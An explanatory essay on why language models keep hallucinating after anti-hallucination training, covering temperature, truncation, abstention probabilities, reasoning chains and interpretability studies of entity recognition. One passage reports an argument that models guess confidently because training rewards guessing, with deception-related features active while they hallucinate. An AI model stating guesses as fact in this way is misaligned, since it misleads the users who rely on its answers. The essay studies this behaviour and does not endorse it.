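# Temperature-1 sampling and the persistence of hallucination after anti-hallucination training

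## Temperature, abstention and the puzzle of remaining hallucinations

Language models are programs that generate text one token at a time, where a token is a short word or a fragment of a longer one. They produce something that looks like an answer to almost any question. A hallucination is a specific, plausible but false claim that the model states as fact. Developers train models to abstain, for example by saying "I don't know", when they do not know the answer. This training reduces hallucinations but does not eliminate them. One proposed reason is the final step in generating each token, when software draws the token at random according to the model's probabilities. The temperature setting controls how often this draw selects an unlikely token.

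In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots about Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation and got three different titles, all plausible but false. ChatGPT gave a title about boosting and online algorithms. DeepSeek gave one about algebraic methods and said the degree was from Harvard in 2005. Llama gave one about learning and playing games and said the degree was from MIT in 2007.

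In that case a true answer at least exists. Nobody can know who will be president of Russia in 2080, so the only good response to that question is to abstain. Llama 3, a family of models from Meta, includes both base and instruction-tuned models. The base model, which Meta trained only to predict the next token of text, answers the question with the name Sergei Ivanov. The instruction-tuned model is the same network after post-training, the later training on demonstrations, preferences or rewards that turns a base model into an assistant, and it replies that it does not know. The base model is working as trained even though the name is a bad prediction, because its training text includes fiction and forecasts as well as facts, and in such text a sentence about a future president tends to continue with a name.

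The base model can also abstain if the prompt presents the text as the output of a system that does not hallucinate. It then answers "I don't know" for 2080 and still names a president for 2018. But at temperature 1, it sometimes still hallucinates. This observation concerns a base model under a special prompt and comes with no count of how often the abstention failed. The post-trained model might abstain far more reliably. Still, the observation raises the possibility that "I don't know" is only the most likely of several responses for any model, and that the others sometimes appear because the software samples at random.

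### From scores to a random draw

At every step the network gives each token in its vocabulary a raw score, the logit. Vocabularies are large. Mistral-Small-3.1-24B has 131,072 tokens, according to Moslonka, Garnier and colleagues (2025), in *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate*, which develops a method for spotting hallucinations from a model's token probabilities. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. With temperature T, the probability of token i is

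p_i = exp(l_i / T) / Σ_m exp(l_m / T)

where l_i is the logit of token i and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The software divides every logit by T, exponentiates, and then divides by the total. Suppose that a model has to continue the sentence "The capital of Australia is" and that only three tokens are in play, with the invented logits below.

| Token | Logit | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
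| Canberra | 4 | 98.0% | 84.4% | 62.9% |
| Sydney | 2 | 1.8% | 11.4% | 23.1% |
| Melbourne | 1 | 0.2% | 4.2% | 14.0% |

The tokens are in the same order in every column, and only the gaps between their probabilities change. At T = 1, Canberra is about 7 times as likely as Sydney. Halving the temperature squares that ratio, to about 55, and doubling the temperature takes its square root, about 2.7. When there are only two options, the difference between their logits is enough to describe the whole choice. That difference equals the log of the odds at T = 1 and is commonly called the logit as well.

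As T falls towards 0, the probability of the token with the highest logit approaches 1. The limit is greedy decoding, in which the software always picks the most likely next token. As T grows without bound, all tokens in the vocabulary approach equal probability and the output becomes random. In practice, responses can still vary slightly at a temperature of 0, as both Google Cloud, in *Content generation parameters*, and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, have warned.

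A response is a chain of such draws, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Most draws involve little choice. In 180,000 tokens that Mistral-Small generated at T = 1, Moslonka and colleagues found that all the tokens outside the ten most likely at a step typically shared less than 0.01% of the probability. Their detector uses the largest spikes in uncertainty as well as the average, because a single very uncertain token can mark a hallucination in an otherwise confident response. The question about 2080 may produce such a token near the start of the reply, where one option leads towards "I don't know" and another towards a name. Once the model has drawn the first token of a name, the rest of the name follows almost automatically, because each prediction is conditioned on the text so far. An abstention can also begin in many ways ("I don't know", "Nobody can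 say"), so the probability that a model abstains is a sum over all of them.

### Why temperature 1 is the reference point

A temperature of 1 leaves the logits unchanged, so the model samples from the same probabilities that next-token training optimizes. For each token in the training text, the penalty is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. Over a large body of text, the average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. If a phrase continues with one name 30% of the time and another 70% of the time, the model minimizes its penalty by giving them probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. At T = 0.5, the same logits would yield the rarer name in only about 16% of samples, so the output would no longer match the frequencies the model learned.

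This fit between the probability a model gives its answers and how often they are right is called calibration. In a talk for the research organisation FAR.AI, also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Santosh Vempala explains that any local optimum of the next-token penalty is calibrated in the sense his analysis requires. He adds that post-training reduces both hallucination and calibration, citing measurements in an OpenAI technical report. So after post-training, an answer with a probability of 0.3 at T = 1 still appears in 30% of samples, but it need not be right 30% of the time.

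Post-training usually uses the same temperature. In reinforcement learning, the model generates responses, a reward function scores them, and an update raises or lowers their probabilities. Developers commonly sample the responses at T = 1 so that the update changes the same probabilities that produced them. This is a convention, and developers who sample at another temperature can correct for the mismatch. Moslonka and colleagues point out that the inference library vLLM and OpenAI's interface also typically compute the probabilities they report from the raw logits, as if T were 1, even when the user samples at a lower temperature.

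### What the vendors allow

The large vendors have long shipped models with a default temperature of 1, and a growing number of those models don't let users change it. GPT-5 supports only the default, and OpenAI's interface returns an error if a developer requests 0.2. A user posted the error message on OpenAI's developer forum, in the thread *GPT-5 models*. According to the software company Vstorm, the later models GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 accept a temperature setting if the user sets the reasoning effort to "none", which makes the model answer without first reasoning in text. GPT-5.4 follows the same rule.

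Anthropic used to let developers set the temperature from 0 to 1, with a default of 1.0, and recommended values near 0 for analytical questions. Among its newer models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 return an error for any temperature other than the default. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) record that in August 2026 the company removed the parameter from the main methods of its Python library, and in October it warned developers that setting the parameter can cause an error on Claude Haiku 5.5. LiteLLM, which makes software for connecting to many models, documents the same error for Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Create a Message*, the reference page for its main interface, no longer lists temperature as a parameter. A few older models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, still accept other values.

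Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide* strongly recommends keeping the temperature at 1.0 because the models' reasoning is "optimized for the default setting" and lower values may cause looping or worse performance on hard mathematical problems. Training at T = 1 would naturally have this result, though Google does not give the reason. Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite ignore any temperature the user sets, and Google has announced that future generations will return an error instead. For more predictable output, Google suggests writing explicit rules into the system instruction, the standing text that a developer puts before the conversation.

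Even when the temperature defaults to 1, servers can alter the draw with a cut-off such as top-p, which keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities reach a chosen total and discards the rest. In Google Cloud's example, three tokens have probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and a top-p of 0.5 excludes the last of them. A cut-off can remove some rare false answers along with other rare tokens. However, users of the models with a fixed temperature cannot lower it, which is the textbook remedy for unwanted randomness, so the probability that training has left on false answers matters much more.

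### The sampling argument and its rivals

The sampling explanation of remaining hallucinations rests on three premises:

1. Before anti-hallucination training (any post-training meant to replace false answers with correct ones or abstentions), the model gives false answers some probability.
2. The training shrinks that probability without removing it.
3. Sampling at temperature 1 reproduces whatever is left, in proportion.

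If all three claims hold, some hallucination will remain. A model that abstains in 95% of samples on a question with no knowable answer will make something up in about one sample in 20, even without any malfunction. Few people would dispute that base models give false answers some probability, since this follows from what they learn to predict. The claim about sampling is close to a definition, as long as no cut-off excludes unlikely tokens.

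The argument depends on the claim about training, which has a trivial reading and a serious one. The trivial reading is that training cannot reduce any token's probability to exactly zero, because softmax gives every token a nonzero probability when the logits are finite. This is true, but it does not explain the remaining hallucinations, since users would almost never see a false answer with a probability of one in a trillion. The serious reading is that training typically stops while false answers are still likely enough for users to notice, with a probability of, say, one in 20 or one in 500. Whether this happens depends on how training works in practice and cannot be derived from the mathematics of softmax.

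Even then, the sampling argument covers only errors that appear in some samples but not others. For example, two hypothetical models might be asked the same 100 questions, none of which either can answer. One abstains with a probability of 95% on every question. The other always abstains on 95 of the questions and always invents an answer to the remaining five. With one sample per question at T = 1, both have an expected residual hallucination rate of 5% of responses, so this rate alone would not distinguish them. Under greedy decoding, the first model would stop hallucinating (ignoring the fact that an abstention can be worded in several ways), while the second would still invent answers to the same five questions. These are rigid errors, which a model repeats in most samples, so lowering the temperature does not remove them.

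We would expect rigid errors if the model misjudges whether it has an answer, which is one of the two main rival explanations. On this account, post-training has taught the model to abstain when it lacks an answer, but its internal signal for this is unreliable. A half-familiar name or a familiar type of question triggers the same confident reply each time someone asks. Llama 3's abstention about 2080 is an easy case, since the date alone shows that the answer is unavailable. A thesis title is much harder, because the title exists and many people's thesis titles appear in training text.

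The other rival explanation is that the rewards are at fault. If training gives a wrong answer the same score as "I don't know", guessing can raise the score but never lower it. *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that guessing is then the rational strategy, even if it raises the chance of being right only from 0 to 0.001%, and that models keep guessing in ordinary use. As evidence, the essay cites findings that features related to deception are active inside models while they hallucinate. If this holds widely, it counts against the idea that the model has misjudged its own knowledge, at least in those cases, because the network would be registering that something is wrong with the answer while producing it.

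The essay also fits the sampling argument better than its title suggests. It describes post-training as starting from constant hallucination and reducing the rate to a level companies find acceptable, which is very nearly the claim that training shrinks the probability of false answers without eliminating it. A reward for guessing could partly explain the size of the remaining probability. It could also make a guess the most likely response to some questions, in which case greedy decoding would produce it every time. The pattern of errors across repeated samples can therefore distinguish a stray draw from a rigid error, but it cannot by itself show whether a rigid error comes from poor self-knowledge or from a reward that favoured the guess.

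## Abstention as a probability

In the simplest case, a single token determines whether a model abstains or states something false. Let v = a − b, where a is the logit of the abstaining token and b is the logit of the false one. Abstention is more likely than the false answer when v is positive and less likely when v is negative. The value of v varies from question to question, depending on how strongly the network represents that it lacks the answer.

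At temperature T, softmax gives the abstaining token the probability

exp(a/T) / (exp(a/T) + exp(b/T))

Dividing the top and the bottom by exp(a/T) leaves only the difference between the logits:

P(abstain) = 1 / (1 + exp(−v/T)) = σ(v/T)

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) is the logistic function. The abstention probability is σ(v) at T = 1 and σ(v/T) at temperature T. The odds of abstaining at temperature T are therefore the odds at T = 1 raised to the power 1/T. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) derives an equivalent formula for a model that copies bit strings, and points out that changing the temperature amounts to swapping the model for one with different confidence at T = 1.

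If a model abstains on a question in 90% of samples at T = 1, the odds of abstention are 9 to 1, and v is ln 9, or about 2.2. At T = 0.5 the odds become 9² = 81 to 1, so the model hallucinates in one sample out of 82. The table gives the share of samples that are hallucinations at other temperatures, for this question and for a second one on which the model abstains in 40% of samples at T = 1 and otherwise gives one particular false answer.

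| Temperature | Hallucinations, if abstention is 90% at T = 1 | Hallucinations, if abstention is 40% at T = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 1.2% | 69% |
| 0.7 | 4.2% | 64% |
| 1 | 10% | 60% |
| 1.5 | 19% | 57% |

Developers who run open models often start with a temperature below 1. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, 2026) lists a default of 0.6 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 0.8 for the inference program llama.cpp, while Mistral's model cards suggest 0.15. On the question with 90% abstention, these settings would reduce the hallucination rate to 2.5%, 6% and less than one in two million, respectively.

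A chance of abstaining that looks fairly safe for a single question can be a poor safeguard over a page of text. A biography, for example, might call for ten facts that the model does not know. If the model has a 90% chance of abstaining on each fact at T = 1, and the draws are independent, about 65% of such biographies contain at least one invention. At T = 0.5, the share falls to about 12%. Real draws are not independent, since a model that has already made up a birthplace may be more likely to make up a school as well.

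### Greedy decoding as a majority rule

In the right-hand column of the table, lowering the temperature makes things worse, because the model abstains in 40% of samples at T = 1 but never under greedy decoding. Dividing v by a smaller T moves it further from zero without changing its sign, so whichever of answering and abstaining is already more likely becomes even more likely. Greedy decoding is the limit of this process and always picks the more likely of the two.

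*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) treats abstention the same way in its analysis of reinforcement learning, except that its v measures the pull towards answering. The model samples between answering and abstaining during training but chooses greedily at deployment, where only the sign of the logit matters. At deployment, the model therefore behaves identically on a question where the gate is at 51% and one where it is at 99%.

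The effect on a whole set of questions depends on how many fall on each side. Suppose half the questions resemble the 90% case and half the 40% case. The overall hallucination rate is 35% of responses at T = 1, 34% at T = 0.7, 35% at T = 0.5 and 50% under greedy decoding. When the model can only abstain or give the false answer, as here, the greedy rate is the share of questions on which the false answer is more likely. An average that barely changes with temperature is therefore hard to interpret. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) reports that complete recall in four open models changed by less than half a percentage point between T = 0 and T = 1. This might mean that the leading answers had similar probabilities on only a few questions, or that gains and losses cancelled out.

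### How wording moves the gate

So far we have assumed that abstaining and answering each correspond to a single token. In practice there are many false answers, which may or may not start with the same token. Suppose a model is asked for a woman's birthday, which it doesn't know. At T = 1, "I don't know" has a probability of 30%, and the remaining 70% is spread evenly over the days of the year. On the majority reading, greedy decoding should produce a hallucination.

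If the model replies with a bare date such as "March 14", a false answer can start with any of twelve months, each with a probability of about 6%. The token that opens "I don't know" has a probability of 30%, five times that of any month, so under greedy decoding the model always abstains. If the model instead answers in full sentences, and every false answer opens with "She was born", that opening has the remaining 70%. Greedy decoding then selects it, and the model goes on to give a date unless it abandons the answer mid-sentence, as some models do. The model has the same knowledge in both cases and assigns the same 30% probability to "I don't know".

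When the false answers divide their probability equally among K opening tokens, the log of the odds of abstention at temperature T is

v/T + (1/T − 1) ln K

with v still standing for the log of the odds at T = 1. The second term is zero at T = 1 and positive below it, so cooling favours abstention over a divided field. With twelve months, abstention overtakes all the dates combined once the temperature drops below about 0.66.

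The probability of abstaining can also be divided among several first tokens. Suppose a model abstains 90% of the time, with ten possible first tokens at 9% each, while the false answer has a single first token at 10%. Greedy decoding then picks the false answer every time, and sampling at T = 0.5 raises the hallucination rate from 10% to 11%. This is an extreme case, since an assistant that has learned a stock phrase for abstaining will concentrate most of the probability there. Still, the zero in the first table holds only if one abstaining token is more probable than every token that begins a false answer.

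Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named the general problem in *Surface Form Competition*. They noticed that strings such as "computer" and "PC" compete for probability even when they express the same answer, so the most probable string may not express the most probable answer.

In an older generation of chatbots, the birthday effect showed up as unwanted "I don't know" replies. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, trained a network on 20 million conversation pairs from film subtitles and ranked its possible replies. For "How old are you?" the top reply was "I don't know", with an average log-probability of −0.79, while "Twenty-five" scored −1.64 and "Eight" −1.71. The phrase was common in the training data, and no single age matched it. *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020) notes that "dull responses are dull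 in the similar way", whereas specific ones all differ. Li and colleagues considered these replies a defect and changed the scoring to get rid of them.

### Sharpening tokens and sharpening answers

The dependence on wording arises because temperature acts on one token at a time. One could instead sharpen the distribution over complete answers by raising each answer's probability to the power 1/T and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) calls the result the power distribution and shows that, contrary to a common assumption, ordinary low-temperature sampling does not produce it.

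Token-level temperature adds up the probabilities of all the responses that begin with a given token and then raises the sum to the power α = 1/T. The power distribution raises each response's probability to the power α before adding. With α = 2, token-level temperature gives the opening "She was born" a weight of 0.7² = 0.49. The power distribution gives it the sum of 365 squares, each about 0.0019², or roughly 0.0013. "I don't know" is a single response with a probability of 0.3, so its weight is 0.09 under both.

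The share of samples with an invented birthday then depends heavily on the method:

| Temperature, or 1/α | Token by token, answers open with a month | Token by token, answers open with "She was born" | Whole answers sharpened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 0.7 | 54% | 77% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 84% | 1.5% |
| Limit at 0 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Sharpening whole answers gives the same result whether the replies open with a month or with "She was born", because it ignores where the dates diverge. *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (2026) analyzes a case like the birthday one, in which one opening has a smaller probability and a single continuation, while the other has a larger probability spread over many continuations. It proves that, with enough continuations, token-level temperature nearly always selects the second opening and the power distribution nearly always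 selects the first.

*Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) shows that the two methods give the same probabilities for the last token of a response, because no continuations remain to be counted. The same is therefore true for a multiple-choice question that the model answers with one letter. The methods differ for sentences, and the temperature setting that vendors expose works at the token level. Sampling from the power distribution takes extra computation because the software has to compare whole continuations before it can choose an early token.

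The power distribution favours "I don't know" here because the abstention is one fixed string, while there are many possible dates. It does not favour honest answers in general. If the model gave a single false date a 60% probability, sharpening whole answers would make that date even more likely, just as greedy decoding does.

### Models that reason first

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they reply, and the gate then depends on what the chain contains. Let p_T(r) be the probability that the model produces chain r at temperature T, and let v_r be the gate's logit after that chain. The abstention probability becomes an average over all the chains the model might have written:

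P(abstain) = Σ_r p_T(r) σ(v_r/T)

An abstention probability of 95% at T = 1 could arise in two ways. Every chain of thought might leave the model 95% likely to abstain, in which case greedy decoding of the final reply would remove the hallucinations. Or 95% of chains might always lead to abstention and the other 5% always to a false answer. Lowering the temperature only for the final reply would then have no effect, because the chain already determines whether the model abstains. Lowering it to zero throughout would make the model follow the same chain every time, but that chain might be among the 5%.

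Suppose a model's reasoning can start in four ways. One, with a probability of 40%, starts from a half-remembered date and always ends by stating it. The other three, with a probability of 20% each, look for evidence in different ways, find none, and end in "I don't know". At T = 1 the model abstains in 60% of samples, so a majority vote over many samples would favour abstaining. But the model states the date in 57% of samples at T = 0.5, and in all of them under greedy decoding. Choosing the most likely token at each step therefore doesn't always produce the answer that most chains reach at T = 1.

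There is good evidence that small choices can redirect a text in this way. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) tested GPT-3.5 on seven tasks and found individual tokens, including some spaces, that sharply changed what followed. In the related case of refusals, *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found in four reasoning models that the outcome varied much less once the chain was fixed. However, *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that reasoning models often gave a confident final answer even after expressing uncertainty in their chains. In the notation above, v_r is low for such chains, where one would hope for it to be high.

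*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) compared greedy decoding with majority voting on grade-school math word problems, using Google's PaLM-540B. Greedy decoding got 56.5% of the problems right. Sampling 40 chains of reasoning per problem and taking the most common final answer got 74.4% right. The model was the same in both conditions, so on many problems the greedy chain must have led to a different answer from the most common one in the samples. Those problems all had answers, and it's an open question whether the gap would be as large for abstention.

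Sharpening whole chains does not recover the majority either. It favors the most probable chain, whereas a vote adds up all the chains that reach the same conclusion. In the four-way example, if each direction corresponds to one chain, squaring the probabilities gives 0.16 for the false date and 0.12 for the three abstentions together. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, compared majority votes over eight ordinary chains with majority votes over eight chains sampled from a power distribution with α = 4. Sharpening lowered the score in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark, by as much as 18.5 points. This could happen even when sharpening raised the total probability of correct chains, because the strongest wrong answer gained more.

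### What truncation removes

Truncation can remove a false answer altogether, which no temperature above zero can do. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens. A typical k, such as 50, doesn't affect the choice between abstaining and answering, since both options rank near the top. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. On the question with 90% abstention, a top-p of 0.9 keeps only the abstaining token, so hallucinations drop from 10% to zero, while a top-p of 0.95 keeps both tokens and leaves the rate at 10%.

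Like a low temperature, top-p favors whichever is already more likely, abstention or a false answer. If a false answer has 92% of the probability and abstention has the other 8%, a top-p of 0.9 removes the abstention. Top-p also does little when the probability is spread over many false answers. In the birthday example with bare dates, it takes "I don't know" and eleven of the twelve months to reach 90%, so the cut-off removes one month and hallucinations fall only from 70% to 68%.

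A newer rule called min-p discards every token whose probability is less than a set fraction of the top token's. With a fraction of 0.1 and T = 1, it removes the false answer from a two-way gate when v exceeds ln 10, or about 2.3. In the 90% case, v is 2.2, just below this threshold, so the false answer can still be sampled.

The order in which temperature and truncation are applied also matters. According to Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, the widely used inference engines vLLM and SGLang apply temperature first, while llama.cpp truncates first by default. Suppose the gate gives abstention a probability of 85% and a false answer 15%, with T = 0.7 and a top-p of 0.9. If temperature comes first, abstention rises to 92%, which exceeds the top-p threshold, so the false answer is removed. If truncation comes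 first, both tokens survive, and temperature then reduces the false answer to about 8%. Two servers with the same model and settings could therefore produce different hallucination rates in this case, zero on one and about one in thirteen on the other.

The two-token formula becomes less reliable above T = 1. The figure of 19% at T = 1.5 assumes that only two tokens are possible, but raising the temperature also makes tens of thousands of other tokens more likely. Roush and colleagues counted how many tokens a top-p of 0.9 kept at each step in long texts by ten models. The median was 2 at T = 1 and about 90,000 at T = 2. La Rosa found that six of thirteen open models lost 17 to 38 points on a multiple-choice benchmark between T = 0.7 and T = 1.3. These models ran on to the length limit or never stated an answer, while their share of wrong answers did not rise. A model at T = 1.5 may well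 therefore produce gibberish where the formula predicts a plausible falsehood.

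## How a model decides whether it knows the answer

The network computes the logit v for each question, and the probability of abstaining is σ(v/T). Researchers have traced part of this computation and found that it depends heavily on whether the network recognizes the person or thing in the question, which is different from remembering the fact the user wants.

### A default that recognition switches off

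Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) summarizes experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers broke the network's activity down into features, patterns that each tend to respond to one recognizable concept, and traced how the features strengthen or suppress one another. When a user asks a question, a group of "can't answer" features is on by default and pushes the model towards replying that it has too little information to answer. If the question is about someone familiar, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, "known entity" features suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers. If the question is about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, the "can't answer" features stay on and the model declines to answer. When the researchers artificially switched on the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model stated quite consistently that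 he plays chess.

The model declines to answer by default only when it is responding as the assistant. If the prompt is only the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", without the format of a conversation, the same model continues with "pickleball".

The suppression can also happen when it shouldn't, without any intervention. The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it named a famous paper on image recognition that Karpathy did not write. Several of the known-entity features were active, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan. When the researchers inhibited these features strongly enough, the model abstained. It also abstained, with no intervention, when they asked about a less famous researcher. The features respond to the person's name, which the model can recognize without having learned the particular fact needed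 to answer.

This account is incomplete. The interventions had to be much stronger than the features' natural activity to have interesting effects, and switching on the "unknown name" features did not make the model decline to answer about Michael Jordan. Anthropic acknowledges that even on short prompts its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation.

Independent evidence for a recognition signal came slightly earlier, from smaller open models. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They found two signals in the middle layers of the network. One responds to known entities of all four types, such as the film *12 Angry Men*, and the other responds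 to unknown ones, such as the non-existent *20 Angry Men*.

Ferrando and colleagues then asked the chat version of the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the unknown-entity signal raised abstention to almost 100%, and removing the signal from the network's weights reduced abstention sharply. Strengthening the known-entity signal reduced abstention only slightly. The larger Gemma 2 9B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B showed similar but weaker effects. The researchers had located both signals using the base model, yet these also controlled abstention in the chat model. Post-training therefore seems to have connected an existing recognition signal to a new response, and any errors in that signal would carry over to the response.

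Several groups have since rebuilt the tracing method for small open models. Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and researchers from five organisations, including Anthropic, report in an article that these versions reproduced many of the original findings. They also caution that each traced graph explains a single prompt and does not establish a general rule. The replications support the method more than they support the known-entity circuit. The Gemma experiments remain the closest independent test of that circuit.

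### Where recognition misleads

The abstention default does not always stay in place for unrecognized names, even invented ones. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) tests models with questions about made-up subjects, such as which constellation the star Bolo-03459 belongs to, and counts any definite answer as a hallucination. Models often give one. The proposed reason is the type of question. For some relations, such as the one between a star and its constellation, the network seems to use a simple, roughly linear rule that turns almost any subject into a plausible answer, so the model can easily produce an answer even when it has no information about the subject.

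Models also differ in how they treat obscure names. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), which measures how well models recognize people and other entities, finds that models generally abstain more as recognition falls. But some of the models it tests never abstain and always produce a confident biography. Developers have to train a model to abstain by default, and some have done so more than others.

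*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tests questions about scientists in which a wrong candidate competes with the right one. The paper attributes the errors to specific associations, such as a scientist's link to an institution or an award, which can override the condition in the question that rules the candidate out. Fame alone does not explain the errors, because models hallucinated less in every setting when the wrong candidate was the more famous one. For one Claude configuration, the rate fell from 34% to 17%.

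Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) show in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* why such associations are hard to train away. They had Llama 3 8B and a Mistral model complete 12,293 factual sentences using greedy decoding. For each false completion, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the end of the sentence and measured how much the model's predictions changed. A large change meant the model had drawn on something it associated with the subject, as in "Barack Obama was born in the city of Chicago", since Obama and Chicago often appear together in training text. A small change meant the name had contributed little, as when a model gives Portland as the birthplace of an unknown Brenda Johnston.

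About 16% of Llama's 8,787 false completions came from associations. Inside the network, these errors look much like correct answers. The probability of the answer separated other errors from correct answers with a score of 0.86, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but the score was 0.49 for errors based on associations.

The researchers then trained Llama to abstain on 1,000 unassociated errors while keeping 1,000 correct answers unchanged. They tested it on new examples of each kind:

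| What the model did before training | Share on which it abstained afterwards |
|---|---|
| False answer with no association behind it | 82% |
| False answer based on an association | 28% |
| Correct answer | 29.5% |

The trained model treated false associations almost exactly like correct answers. Training directly on errors of association raised abstention on them only to 33%. These results come from small models and short completions, and larger models may be better at separating false associations from correct answers. Still, the results explain how anti-hallucination training can work well on obscure subjects and fail on familiar ones, where errors are rarer but harder to detect. Among the least popular subjects, 95% of Llama's answers were false, but almost none of the errors came from associations. Among the most popular, 48% were false, and associations accounted for more than a quarter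 of those errors.

### Measured confidence and the choice to abstain

A model's confidence in its answer depends partly on recognition. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested in four phases how confidence relates to abstention. They converted 1,000 questions from SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions with short answers, to multiple choice, with one correct and three false options each. Some false options are easy to rule out, such as "Golden Gate" as a candidate for a 2010 engineering award.

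In the first phase, the models had to choose one of the four options, and GPT-4o got 63.7% right. The researchers used the probability of the chosen option as a measure of confidence. These raw probabilities were much too high, so they divided the logits by a constant, which they fitted on 1,000 other questions to bring confidence into line with accuracy. This is the same operation as raising the temperature, but here it changed only the measured confidence, not the answers.

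The second phase added abstention as a fifth option. GPT-4o now gave 30.0% correct answers and 13.4% wrong ones, and abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Correct answers had fallen by 34 percentage points, more than the 23-point fall in wrong answers. The prompt encouraged abstention with a false warning that some questions might have no correct option and a reminder that it was "better to be safe than sorry".

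Confidence from the first phase predicted abstention in the second far better than the question's difficulty, its topic or the availability of relevant text on Wikipedia did. Kumaran and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%. This point depends on the other variables in the fit, and their coefficients put it near 56% when confidence is the only predictor. In both fits, the abstention rate falls gradually as confidence rises. In the simpler one, it falls from 78% at a confidence of 30% to 16% at a confidence of 90%.

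Three other models showed the same relationship, with very different levels of caution:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Indifference point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 41.6% | 31.2% | 27.2% | 38% |
| Qwen 80B | 40.1% | 16.1% | 43.8% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 30.0% | 13.4% | 56.6% | 77% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 13.8% | 4.2% | 82.0% | 74% |

The researchers left a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of the questions.

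The third phase tested whether confidence causes abstention. The researchers compared Gemma's internal activity on questions where its best answer had a clear lead over abstention with its activity on questions where the lead was small. They then added or subtracted the difference while the model worked on 500 new questions. Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of them. Steering towards low confidence raised the rate to 66.5%, and steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. Accuracy on the questions it answered changed much less, from 59.2% with low-confidence steering to 53.7% with high-confidence steering. Wrong answers therefore rose from about 14% of all questions to 43%.

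A statistical analysis attributed 67% of the steering effect to a shift of confidence from abstention to the answers, and 26% to a change in how the model turned confidence into a choice. The first figure is less informative than it looks because, under greedy decoding, the model abstains exactly when abstention is the most probable option, so a loss of confidence in abstention is very close to the outcome itself. The steering direction also came from a contrast between answering and abstaining. The experiment shows convincingly that researchers can change the model's choice by intervening inside the network, but it is weaker evidence that a separate sense of confidence causes the change.

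In the fourth phase, the researchers instructed the models to abstain if their confidence was below a stated threshold, which ranged from 0 to 100%. Higher thresholds produced more abstention, but the models did not apply them exactly. When GPT-4o's measured confidence was 80%, it was as likely to abstain as to answer at a threshold of only 46%. The original instruction had little effect on Gemma, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the most effective one. Thirteen of the 20 made Gemma abstain on more than 80% of the questions at the 100% threshold. Rewording the prompt can therefore change how often a model abstains even if its information about the question stays the same.

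The models also rated their first-phase answers in words, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". GPT-4o's ratings barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, scoring 0.55 on the scale where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.75 for measured confidence. Yet the ratings predicted abstention about as well as measured confidence did, so abstention followed even the part of confidence that had little to do with being right. In Gemma, the researchers also used the network's activity to extract a signal of whether the answer was correct. After accounting for both kinds of confidence, they found that this signal did not help predict when the model would abstain.

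### Gradual across questions, or across samples

Temperature-1 sampling does not explain the gradual transition in GPT-4o, because Kumaran and colleagues used greedy decoding for every model except DeepSeek. They also asked each question only once in the second phase, so an abstention rate of 50% at some level of confidence means that GPT-4o abstained on half of the questions at that level, not that it would abstain in half of the samples on any one question.

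Suppose 100 questions have the same measured confidence and GPT-4o abstains on 50 of them. If v is +10 on those 50 and −10 on the others, repeated sampling at T = 1 would almost never change a response. If v is instead +0.1 and −0.1, nearly every question would get a mixture of answers and abstentions. Greedy decoding would abstain on the same 50 questions in both cases.

Some of the gradual slope comes from imperfect measurement. The researchers measured confidence before the models could abstain, and the models partly re-evaluated their answers once they could. In Gemma, internal activity just before the answer predicted abstention well beyond what both confidence measures could explain. Two questions with the same measured confidence can therefore have quite different values of v.

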